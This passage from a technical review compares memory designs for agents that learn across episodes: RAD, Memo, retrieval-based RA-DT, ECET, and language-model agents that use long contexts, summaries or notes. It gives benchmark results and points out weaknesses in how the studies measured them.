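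Gupta and colleagues used different training data from ReLIC. They generated 11,100 object arrangements, compared with ReLIC's 333, and placed fewer objects in each house so that the agent would have to make longer, more deliberate trips. More arrangements should have helped generalisation, but the sparser houses made the task harder. Training length also differed: agents in the main comparison trained for 700 million timesteps, while the ReLIC agent in the long test had trained for a billion. In ReLIC's own results, the ability to learn from earlier episodes developed late in training.

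How success was measured may also matter. Elawady and colleagues reported success by episode number, whereas Gupta and colleagues averaged the episodes that ended within each 500 timesteps. Failed episodes can last 500 timesteps, so a lifetime of 32,000 timesteps may contain only 64 episodes. If an average for the eightieth episode included only the lifetimes that reached it, it would favour those with many quick successes. Running both agents on the same houses with the same measure would resolve much of this uncertainty.

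### A fixed-size version of Memo

The gain from accumulating summaries is hard to measure exactly. Gupta and colleagues also tested a recurrent version that passes only its newest summary to the next segment, and its success rate was about 5 points below Memo's. The paper gives two different accounts of this version's memory size. In the first, it matched the total that Memo accumulates, which would be 512 tokens over a training lifetime. In the second, the sizes were 32 and 64 tokens, with 64 working better and 128 making training unstable. If the second account is correct, Memo had at least eight times as much memory by the end of a training lifetime, and the comparison does not separate the effect of capacity from that of easier training.

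A T-Maze experiment separates them better, because the cue is a single bit. The fixed-size version took ten times as long as Memo to first reach a perfect average score, and never maintained it for three consecutive checkpoints. With accumulated summaries, the gradient from an error at the end of the corridor goes directly to the summary that should have contained the cue, whereas with a fixed-size memory it has to pass through every update in between. In the house search, limiting gradients to the two preceding segments also made learning from earlier episodes much worse, even though the agent kept all its summaries.

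Memo's fixed-size version may understate what a fixed-size memory can do, because it resembles the overwriting rule that performed worse than the gate in RAD's tests. RAD also trains its compressor separately at first and learns by imitation, so it gets a training signal from every recorded action. Memo and its fixed-size version have to learn what to remember from rewards that may arrive thousands of timesteps later.

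### Searching an archive of past episodes

An agent can store its history outside the context window and look up what it needs, instead of summarising it. *Retrieval-Augmented Decision Transformer* (Schmied, Paischer and colleagues, 2024) introduces such an agent, RA-DT, built on the Decision Transformer. The Decision Transformer is a network that receives a desired return as an extra input and outputs actions that should achieve it.

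At the end of each episode, RA-DT cuts the record into pieces and adds them to an archive. Each entry has a key and a value. The key is a vector that represents C consecutive timesteps, and the value is the raw record of those timesteps and the C that followed. To choose an action, the agent turns its latest C timesteps into a query vector q in the same way and finds the 50 keys with the highest cosine similarity. It then ranks these by

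score = similarity(q, key) + α × return of the episode,

with both terms scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The policy attends to the highest-ranked piece, or the top four in the robot tasks, alongside the latest C timesteps. Because each piece includes what happened next, the agent can see where a similar situation led.

One version of RA-DT computes the vectors with a Decision Transformer trained on the same kind of task. Another uses a fixed random mapping to turn observations, actions and rewards into inputs for BERT, a language model trained only on text. Neither version trains the search, but the policy still has to learn to use the results. During outer training, the archive contains pieces from many tasks, and the ranking favours pieces from the same task instead of pieces with a high return. When Schmied and colleagues replaced the search with random pieces from all tasks, the policy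 learned to ignore them and barely improved at test time.

#### Faster learning in grid rooms and mazes

Schmied and colleagues used larger rooms than the original Dark Room, with episodes of 100 to 800 timesteps. Algorithm Distillation and the Decision-Pretrained Transformer had windows of two episodes, which came to 200 timesteps in the smallest room and 1,600 in the largest. RA-DT processed 150 timesteps at a time in the smallest room and 300 in the largest, including the retrieved experience.

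In the smallest room (10 by 10 cells), RA-DT came close to optimal play within 40 episodes. An ordinary Decision Transformer did not improve at all, so the improvement came from retrieval. RA-DT also did best in the larger rooms but fell short of optimal play, while the other methods made little progress. Results were similar in rooms with a key and a door, and in the largest of those, the version with BERT did better than the one trained on the task. In unfamiliar mazes with up to three goals, RA-DT was the only method that improved over 30 episodes. It averaged 0.4 goals per episode, compared with 0.65 in the mazes it had trained on.

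The short windows slowed the other methods but did not stop them from learning. Both continued to improve towards optimal play when Schmied and colleagues gave them 200 episodes in the smallest room. An agent with a two-episode window has to repeat a success before it drops out of context, while an archive keeps it available until the agent needs it again. In a room with one goal, ranking pieces by return also handles much of the exploitation, because it retrieves a successful route as soon as there is one.

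#### No improvement in robot control or video games

RA-DT had the highest average score on unfamiliar tasks from Meta-World, DMControl (another set of simulated robot tasks) and Procgen (a set of video games with randomly generated levels). But no method, including RA-DT, improved from episode to episode on these tasks.

On both robot benchmarks, DMControl and Meta-World, a single task accounts for nearly all of RA-DT's lead over the ordinary Decision Transformer. On a scale where 1 is roughly the best performance in the training data, RA-DT averaged 0.53 on DMControl and the Decision Transformer averaged 0.35. RA-DT scored 1.14 on one walking task, and without that task both methods average about 0.38. Removing the door-unlocking task from Meta-World has a similar effect.

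Forgetting can't explain the lack of improvement, since the archive covered every completed episode. Schmied and colleagues suggest that these environments show the agent most of what it needs to know, so it has little need to use its history during training. They also point to the small number of training tasks (45 in Meta-World, 11 in DMControl and 12 in Procgen). A third possibility is that a network trained only to predict recorded actions does not learn which actions were good. In some Dark Room episodes, RA-DT repeated the same useless movements until time ran out.

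Retrieval keeps the context short but adds search time. In the largest room, RA-DT trained almost seven times as fast as the other methods. It acted slightly more slowly than they did when it searched at every timestep, and about as fast when it searched every 25 timesteps. The archive keeps growing, although the agent can leave out near-duplicates, and with a suitable index the search time grows only logarithmically with the number of entries.

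### A few timesteps from each of 25 episodes

*Efficient Cross-Episode Meta-RL* (Shala, Biedenkapp et al., 2025) introduces ECET, an agent that shortens its history by sampling it. In the main robot-arm experiments, ECET keeps a queue of the last 25 episodes. For each action, it takes five consecutive timesteps from a random place in each past episode and the latest five from the current one. One transformer turns each group of five into a vector, and a second combines the 25 vectors into a description of the task. Attention then computes 1,250 scores per layer, instead of the 15,625 needed for all 125 timesteps in one sequence.

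On types of robot-arm task that were not in its training set, ECET succeeded about 35% of the time after training on 10 task types and about 40% after training on 45. It outperformed the other methods tested, including AMAGO, in both cases. However, its returns were already high in the first test episode and did not rise consistently over the next 49. ECET may have learned a better general policy, but these results are weak evidence that it learned from earlier test episodes.

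The sampling works well for properties that show up throughout an episode, such as how fast a robot should run, but poorly for rare events. A Meta-World episode can last 500 timesteps, so a sample of five has about a 1% chance of including any particular timestep. Increasing the queue to 50 episodes lowered the final success rate on training tasks from 100% to 91%, and taking 25 or 50 timesteps from each episode slowed training.

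### What grows, what is lost and what training has to teach

| Design | What still grows | What the agent loses | What it has to learn in outer training |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAD | Nothing | Details left out of a summary or overwritten later | What to write and when to keep old content |
| Memo | Summaries, by one token for every eight timesteps | Details left out of a segment's summary | What to write, and how to use an ever longer list of summaries |
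| RA-DT | The archive and, slowly, the search time | Access to pieces that the search does not return | How to act on a retrieved piece |
| ECET | Nothing once the queue is full | Episodes older than the queue, and most timesteps of the rest at each action | How to infer the task from fragments |

The best design depends on what the agent needs from its past experience. To tell which of two slot machines pays out more often, it has to combine many outcomes. RAD's memory can do this by keeping running totals, but RA-DT's ranking by return could mislead the agent. Suppose the agent has stored 90 runs of ten pulls on a machine that pays out 50% of the time, and ten such runs on one that pays out 60% of the time. The chance that at least one run contains nine or more payouts is 62% for the worse machine and 38% for the better one. Retrieving the run with the highest return would therefore often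 select a lucky run on the worse machine.

In the house search, RAD and Memo would have to record the strawberry in a summary in case the robot needs it later, much as a recurrent agent would. An archive keeps the full sighting, but RA-DT searches it for situations similar to the current one. A robot in the hallway would mostly retrieve earlier visits to the hallway, so the query would also have to specify the target object. None of these papers tests retrieval on the house search.

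## Observations of language-model agents with long contexts

A language-model agent writes some reasoning and a command, the environment's reply is added to its context, and the model reads the whole text before writing the next command. If its weights stay fixed, the agent can get better at a task only by using information about earlier attempts from its context or an outside store. Context windows now hold about a million tokens, far more than most single attempts need, but in several recent experiments, agents did as well or better with much less of their history in context.

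### Twenty attempts in a million tokens

Anthropic's *Models overview* lists a window of 1 million tokens for all four current Claude models, from the small Haiku 5.5 to Fable 5.2. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists a window of 1,050,000 tokens for that model, with at most 922,000 for input. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026) lists a limit of 1 million tokens, and Google's *Long context* lists windows of 1 million or more for many Gemini models.

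If one attempt at a task takes 50,000 tokens, a million-token window holds 20 attempts. The search agents trained in *LEXIHORIZON* (Nong, Wen and Liu, 2026) had runs of similar length, finishing with 51,000 tokens in context on average when they kept everything they had read. One run in 20 reached about 121,000 tokens, and only eight attempts of that length would fit in the window.

Language models' long context windows hold fewer attempts than their token counts suggest. Game-playing agents use one to three tokens per timestep, whereas a language-model agent that writes a paragraph and reads a page of output may use 1,000. ReLIC's agent, which had a window of 64,000 timesteps, was still improving after 175 episodes.

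Filling the window is also expensive. GPT-6 Astra's input can hold 18 complete attempts of 50,000 tokens each. OpenAI charges $1 per million tokens of cached input and doubles that rate once a prompt exceeds 272,000 tokens. If each attempt consists of 50 actions of 1,000 tokens, rereading the cached history costs about $1.25 during the first attempt and about $88 during the eighteenth.

Twenty outcomes provide little evidence if the only feedback is success or failure. If two approaches succeed as often as the earlier slot machines paid out (50% and 60%), ten attempts with each would give the wrong ranking about a third of the time. But a text record usually contains more than the outcome, and a single error message can rule out an approach permanently.

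### Retries with earlier attempts in the prompt

*Imitation Dominates Reinforcement* (2026) writes the context for attempt t as

C_t = (φ(τ₁, r₁), φ(τ₂, r₂), …, φ(τ_{t−1}, r_{t−1})),

where τᵢ is the record of attempt i, rᵢ is its reward, and φ turns the two into text. In the "direct" version, φ copies the record in full with its reward underneath. Other versions summarise it first.

*Reward Is Enough* (2025) borrows from game-playing agents the idea that actions improve as the context grows. *TR-ICRL* (2026) describes a stronger hypothesis, that performance keeps rising with context length as long as the context stays relevant to the task. The hypothesis does not specify a number of attempts after which the gains should stop. New records could stop being relevant well before the window is full, since a tenth record of the same mistake adds little information after nine others.

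It is also unclear how much the rewards contribute. They made almost no difference in the experiments of Kwon, Koh and colleagues, as one would expect if the model were treating its past attempts as examples to imitate. *Imitation Dominates Reinforcement* takes this view in its full title, which places direct in-context reinforcement learning closer to learning from examples. Even with a longer context window, such an agent would copy habits from its failures too, and would stop improving once new attempts looked like the old ones.

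Training a model over repeated attempts at a task might help, because it rewards early exploration, as in RL². *Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL* evaluates models trained this way by their regret across repeated episodes. Their 32,768-token window is too small for even one attempt from the example above, so the paper's tasks are much shorter. Such a model may also stop improving soon after it passes the number of attempts used in training, as the Adaptive Agent did.

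#### Two ways to misread a retry curve

An agent that learns nothing can appear to improve over repeated attempts if results are reported as the chance of at least one success. If each attempt succeeds with a probability of 20%, that chance is 67% after five attempts, 89% after ten and 99% after 20. Plotted against the number of attempts, this looks like learning that levels off, even though the success rate of each attempt stays at 20%.

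That rate can mislead in the other direction if the agent stops retrying once it succeeds. Suppose half the tasks are easy, with an 80% success rate, and half are hard, with a 10% rate. The first attempt succeeds 45% of the time. The second succeeds only 23% of the time, even though the agent has forgotten nothing, because most of the remaining tasks are hard. A fair test would use the same number of attempts on every task and compare the agent with one that retries from an empty context.

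Pretrained knowledge also makes it hard to tell how much an agent learns in context. A language model may have learned the fix for a well-known bug in pretraining, and an early failure may only prompt it to try that fix. This reveals little about how much the model can learn from 20 attempts at an unfamiliar task. Tasks with arbitrary hidden rules, like the scrambled controls in the CartPole experiment with S5, would separate learning in context from recall. There may be no published test that fills a million-token window with retries of such a task and compares the result with a shorter window.

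### Search agents that discard old results

Most experiments on context management measure whether an agent finishes one long task, so they provide only indirect evidence about retries. The search tasks in *LEXIHORIZON* provide more direct evidence than most. The search engine is sensitive to wording, and a reasonable query may return nothing useful because it uses the wrong form of a name. The agent has to try one query after another and remember which ones have failed.

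Nong, Wen and Liu trained a model with 9 billion parameters to search the live web, read pages and PDF files, and run Python code. The agent's context keeps all of its reasoning and commands but only the five most recent tool outputs, with a short marker in place of each older one. During training, the agent makes 16 attempts at each question. Another language model grades the answers, and any answer that earns some credit gets a bonus of up to 15% for the number of tool calls. Training updates the model's weights, which then stay fixed during the tests.

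The table shows the scores of three agents trained with different settings. Each score is an average over eight attempts per question, and the last column is the share of attempts that ended in a valid answer.

| Context budget | Old tool output | XBench | WebWalkerQA | BrowseComp-ZH | Valid answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128K tokens | Removed | 0.598 | 0.359 | 0.385 | 99.9% |
| 128K tokens | Kept | 0.496 | 0.300 | 0.316 | 96.0% |
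| 64K tokens | Removed | 0.228 | 0.156 | 0.128 | 67.0% |

The model scored 0.511, 0.320 and 0.364 before this training. On these figures, training with complete tool output made it slightly worse. The reward stayed roughly flat during that run, whereas it rose steadily when the agent discarded old output.

Running out of space probably doesn't explain the difference. The agent that kept everything ended with an average of 51,000 tokens in context, well inside its budget, and only the longest runs came near the limit. The agent that discarded old results ended with an average of 19,000. Nong and colleagues think old results interfered with the choice of new queries. The agent that discarded them made 55 tool calls per question instead of 30, so it may also have done better because it searched for longer.

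The 64K result is harder to interpret. Training left that agent far worse than the untrained model. Attempts that hit the limit before giving an answer earned nothing, and the agent drifted towards short, incomplete searches until its reward was close to zero. But with old output removed, 95% of the test runs under the larger budget ended with fewer than 28,400 tokens in context, which would fit easily into 64K. The budget may count text that the agent can no longer see, or attempts may have been longer during training. If the budget does count removed text, the comparison shows the value of searching for longer rather than of keeping more past text in context.

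Discarding old output works only if the agent has already written down the evidence it needs. Nong and colleagues found 55 runs in which the removed output contained evidence for the answer. In 44 of them, the agent had recorded that evidence in its reasoning before the output was removed. The other 11 runs all had more than 40 tool calls, and in runs that long the agent recorded the evidence only two-thirds of the time.

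### One action per context

Belcak, Muralidharan and colleagues (2026), in *You don't need long context*, discarded the agent's reasoning as well. They compared three arrangements, using Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT 5.6 Sol without additional training. In the first, the agent keeps its full history. In the second, it writes a summary whenever the context reaches a set length, then starts a new conversation with only the task and the summary. In the third, it summarizes and restarts after every action.

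They tested the second arrangement on six sets of long tasks, with limits between 8,000 and 48,000 tokens. Across 22 combinations of task set and limit, Opus 4.5 scored between 3.7 points below and 5.6 points above its full-history result, and GPT 5.6 Sol scored between 3.3 below and 4.4 above. Each model lost more than two points in at most five of the 22 combinations. The estimated cost fell by a factor of 2.2 to 8.8.

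Some of these tests involved fairly short contexts. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software bugs, GPT 5.6 Sol used a median of 18,000 tokens when it kept its full history. It scored 84.4% this way and 88.8%, its best score, when it summarised at 36,000 tokens. More than half of its runs never reached that length, so summaries can explain only part of the gain, and some of it is probably due to chance.

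The third arrangement is the stricter test because no run can avoid it. The table gives success rates for SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 command-line tasks.

| Model and task set | Full history | A summary after every action | Longest context with full history | Longest context with summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, SWE-bench | 70.0% | 70.2% | 200K tokens | 16K tokens |
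| Opus 4.5, Terminal-Bench | 47.2% | 51.8% | 130K tokens | 19K tokens |
| GPT 5.6 Sol, SWE-bench | 84.4% | 82.4% | 173K tokens | 15K tokens |
| GPT 5.6 Sol, Terminal-Bench | 87.6% | 84.3% | 133K tokens | 37K tokens |

The 3.3-point drop on Terminal-Bench corresponds to three tasks. An agent that keeps only about a page of text between actions works much like a recurrent network with a readable state, and here it lost little or no performance.

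In these tasks, however, much of the information the agent needs is stored outside the model. A programming agent's edits stay in the files, and it can rerun a test to find out what still fails. But an agent that has to remember the results of its last 15 strategies in a game can't look them up unless someone saved them.

Belcak and colleagues give an example of a task where summaries fail. An agent watches a long series of coin tosses and may later have to report any one of them, so a fixed-length summary must eventually lose some of the results. They propose saving every message in a file that the agent can search, but accept that some tasks may still benefit from a long context.

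### Training an agent to continue from its own summaries

Belcak and colleagues relied on summaries that strong models could already write. In *CompactionRL*, Li, Hou and colleagues (2026) measured how much summaries affect an agent's success rate. They had GLM-4.7-Flash work on 200 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and changed only the model that wrote its summaries. The success rate was 50.5% when GLM-4.7-Flash wrote its own summaries, 49.0% with one replacement and 55.5% with another.

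CompactionRL therefore trains the agent both to write summaries and to act on them. When fewer than 10,240 tokens remain in the context, the model receives an instruction to summarise the goal, what it has done and observed, the errors it hasn't resolved, and its likely next steps. It then continues in a new context that contains the summary and the last two exchanges word for word. It can do this up to three times per task, so a task can span four contexts.

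Training treats each stretch of work and each summary as a separate segment, and gives every segment the reward for the final result. The summaries are not graded separately. A summary that leaves out a vital file name makes failure more likely, so over many tasks the model becomes less likely to write such summaries.

This creates a problem of timing. If every segment ends with the final reward, an early summary looks as if it came just before the success. A second network, the critic, predicts rewards and helps to estimate each token's advantage, a measure of how much better things turned out than expected. Li, Hou and colleagues scale this down according to how much work came afterwards:

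corrected advantage = (γλ)ᴺ × advantage within the segment,

where N is the number of tokens the agent generated in later segments, γ is the discount factor (1 in these experiments), and λ is a number just below 1 that reduces the influence of distant results. They also weight every token equally, so that a task with many summaries doesn't count for more than a task with few. Without the correction, success on SWE-bench fell from 66.4% to 63.0%. Without equal weighting it fell to 60.0%, almost exactly where the model had started.

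The table shows results for GLM-4.5-Air, a model with 106 billion parameters. "RL" stands for ordinary reinforcement learning without summaries.

| Training | Context in the test | SWE-bench Verified | Terminal-Bench 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No RL | 80K, no summaries | 57.8% | 18.0% |
| No RL | 80K, up to three summaries | 59.8% | 21.3% |
| RL with 80K | 80K, up to three summaries | 62.5% | 23.6% |
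| RL with 160K | 160K, no summaries | 64.0% | 22.1% |
| CompactionRL with 80K | 80K, up to three summaries | 66.4% | 26.2% |
| CompactionRL with 80K | 160K, no summaries | 61.8% | 24.2% |

CompactionRL with an 80K context beat ordinary training with a 160K context. But with four 80K contexts, an agent can process up to 320K tokens in total, twice as many as with one 160K context, so the comparison doesn't prove that summaries are better than the full text. The gap on SWE-bench is also only about five tasks out of 200.

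Stronger evidence comes from runs in which both agents used summaries and only the training differed. Li, Hou and colleagues trained one agent to continue from summaries but excluded the summaries' own text from the weight updates. It scored 64.5% and 21.7%. Its summaries got shorter during training, while the full version's got longer and more detailed.

An agent also has to train with the kind of memory it will use. Ordinary training raised the smaller GLM-4.7-Flash from 47.3% to 52.5% on SWE-bench without summaries, but the trained model scored only 48.2% when it had to continue from summaries. The CompactionRL agent did worse in a single 160K window than with its own summaries, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that the gains don't reliably carry over to a single window. The training of GLM-5.2, a model with 750 billion parameters, already includes CompactionRL.

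CompactionRL rewards success on the current task. A summary of failed commands and unresolved errors would help an agent start a new attempt, but this training does not reward the agent for investigating something that would help only in the next attempt.

### Notes that outlast the window

Text summaries can also carry experience from one attempt to the next. If an agent writes a 1,000-token note after each 50,000-token attempt, a million-token window can hold 950 notes and the whole current attempt. Unlike latent summary tokens, notes are readable, and a different model can use them. An agent can also keep its notes in files and open only those it needs, so the window no longer limits how many attempts can influence its behaviour.

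The benefit of file-based memory depends heavily on the model. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it reported that persistent files improved the model's play in the card game Slay the Spire three times as much as they had improved Claude Opus 4.8's. Both models had access to the files, so the difference lay in what they wrote or how they used it.

*Context Language Models* (2026) describes agents that edit their own context under the guidance of a written skill document. A stronger model or the agent itself can revise this document, which can improve the editing without changing any weights. The agents can also learn to edit through reinforcement learning, but the final result is a weak guide to the quality of the edits, because an attempt can succeed despite wasteful edits or fail despite good ones. The training therefore gives an extra reward to successful attempts that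 needed less computation.

An agent's notes can go wrong in ways that a raw record does not. Sheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When to Memorize and When to Stop*, point out that a memory rewritten after every passage can fill up with irrelevant material. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), in *Always-On Agents*, a survey of 435 works, describe how summaries can lose a date or identifier that a later action needs, and how old notes can override new observations because nothing marks the notes as out of date. They also warn that an agent may keep applying a skill distilled from a single success where it no longer fits. An approach that works one time in five will sometimes work on the first attempt, and a note that records only that success gives the agent no reason to doubt the approach next time.
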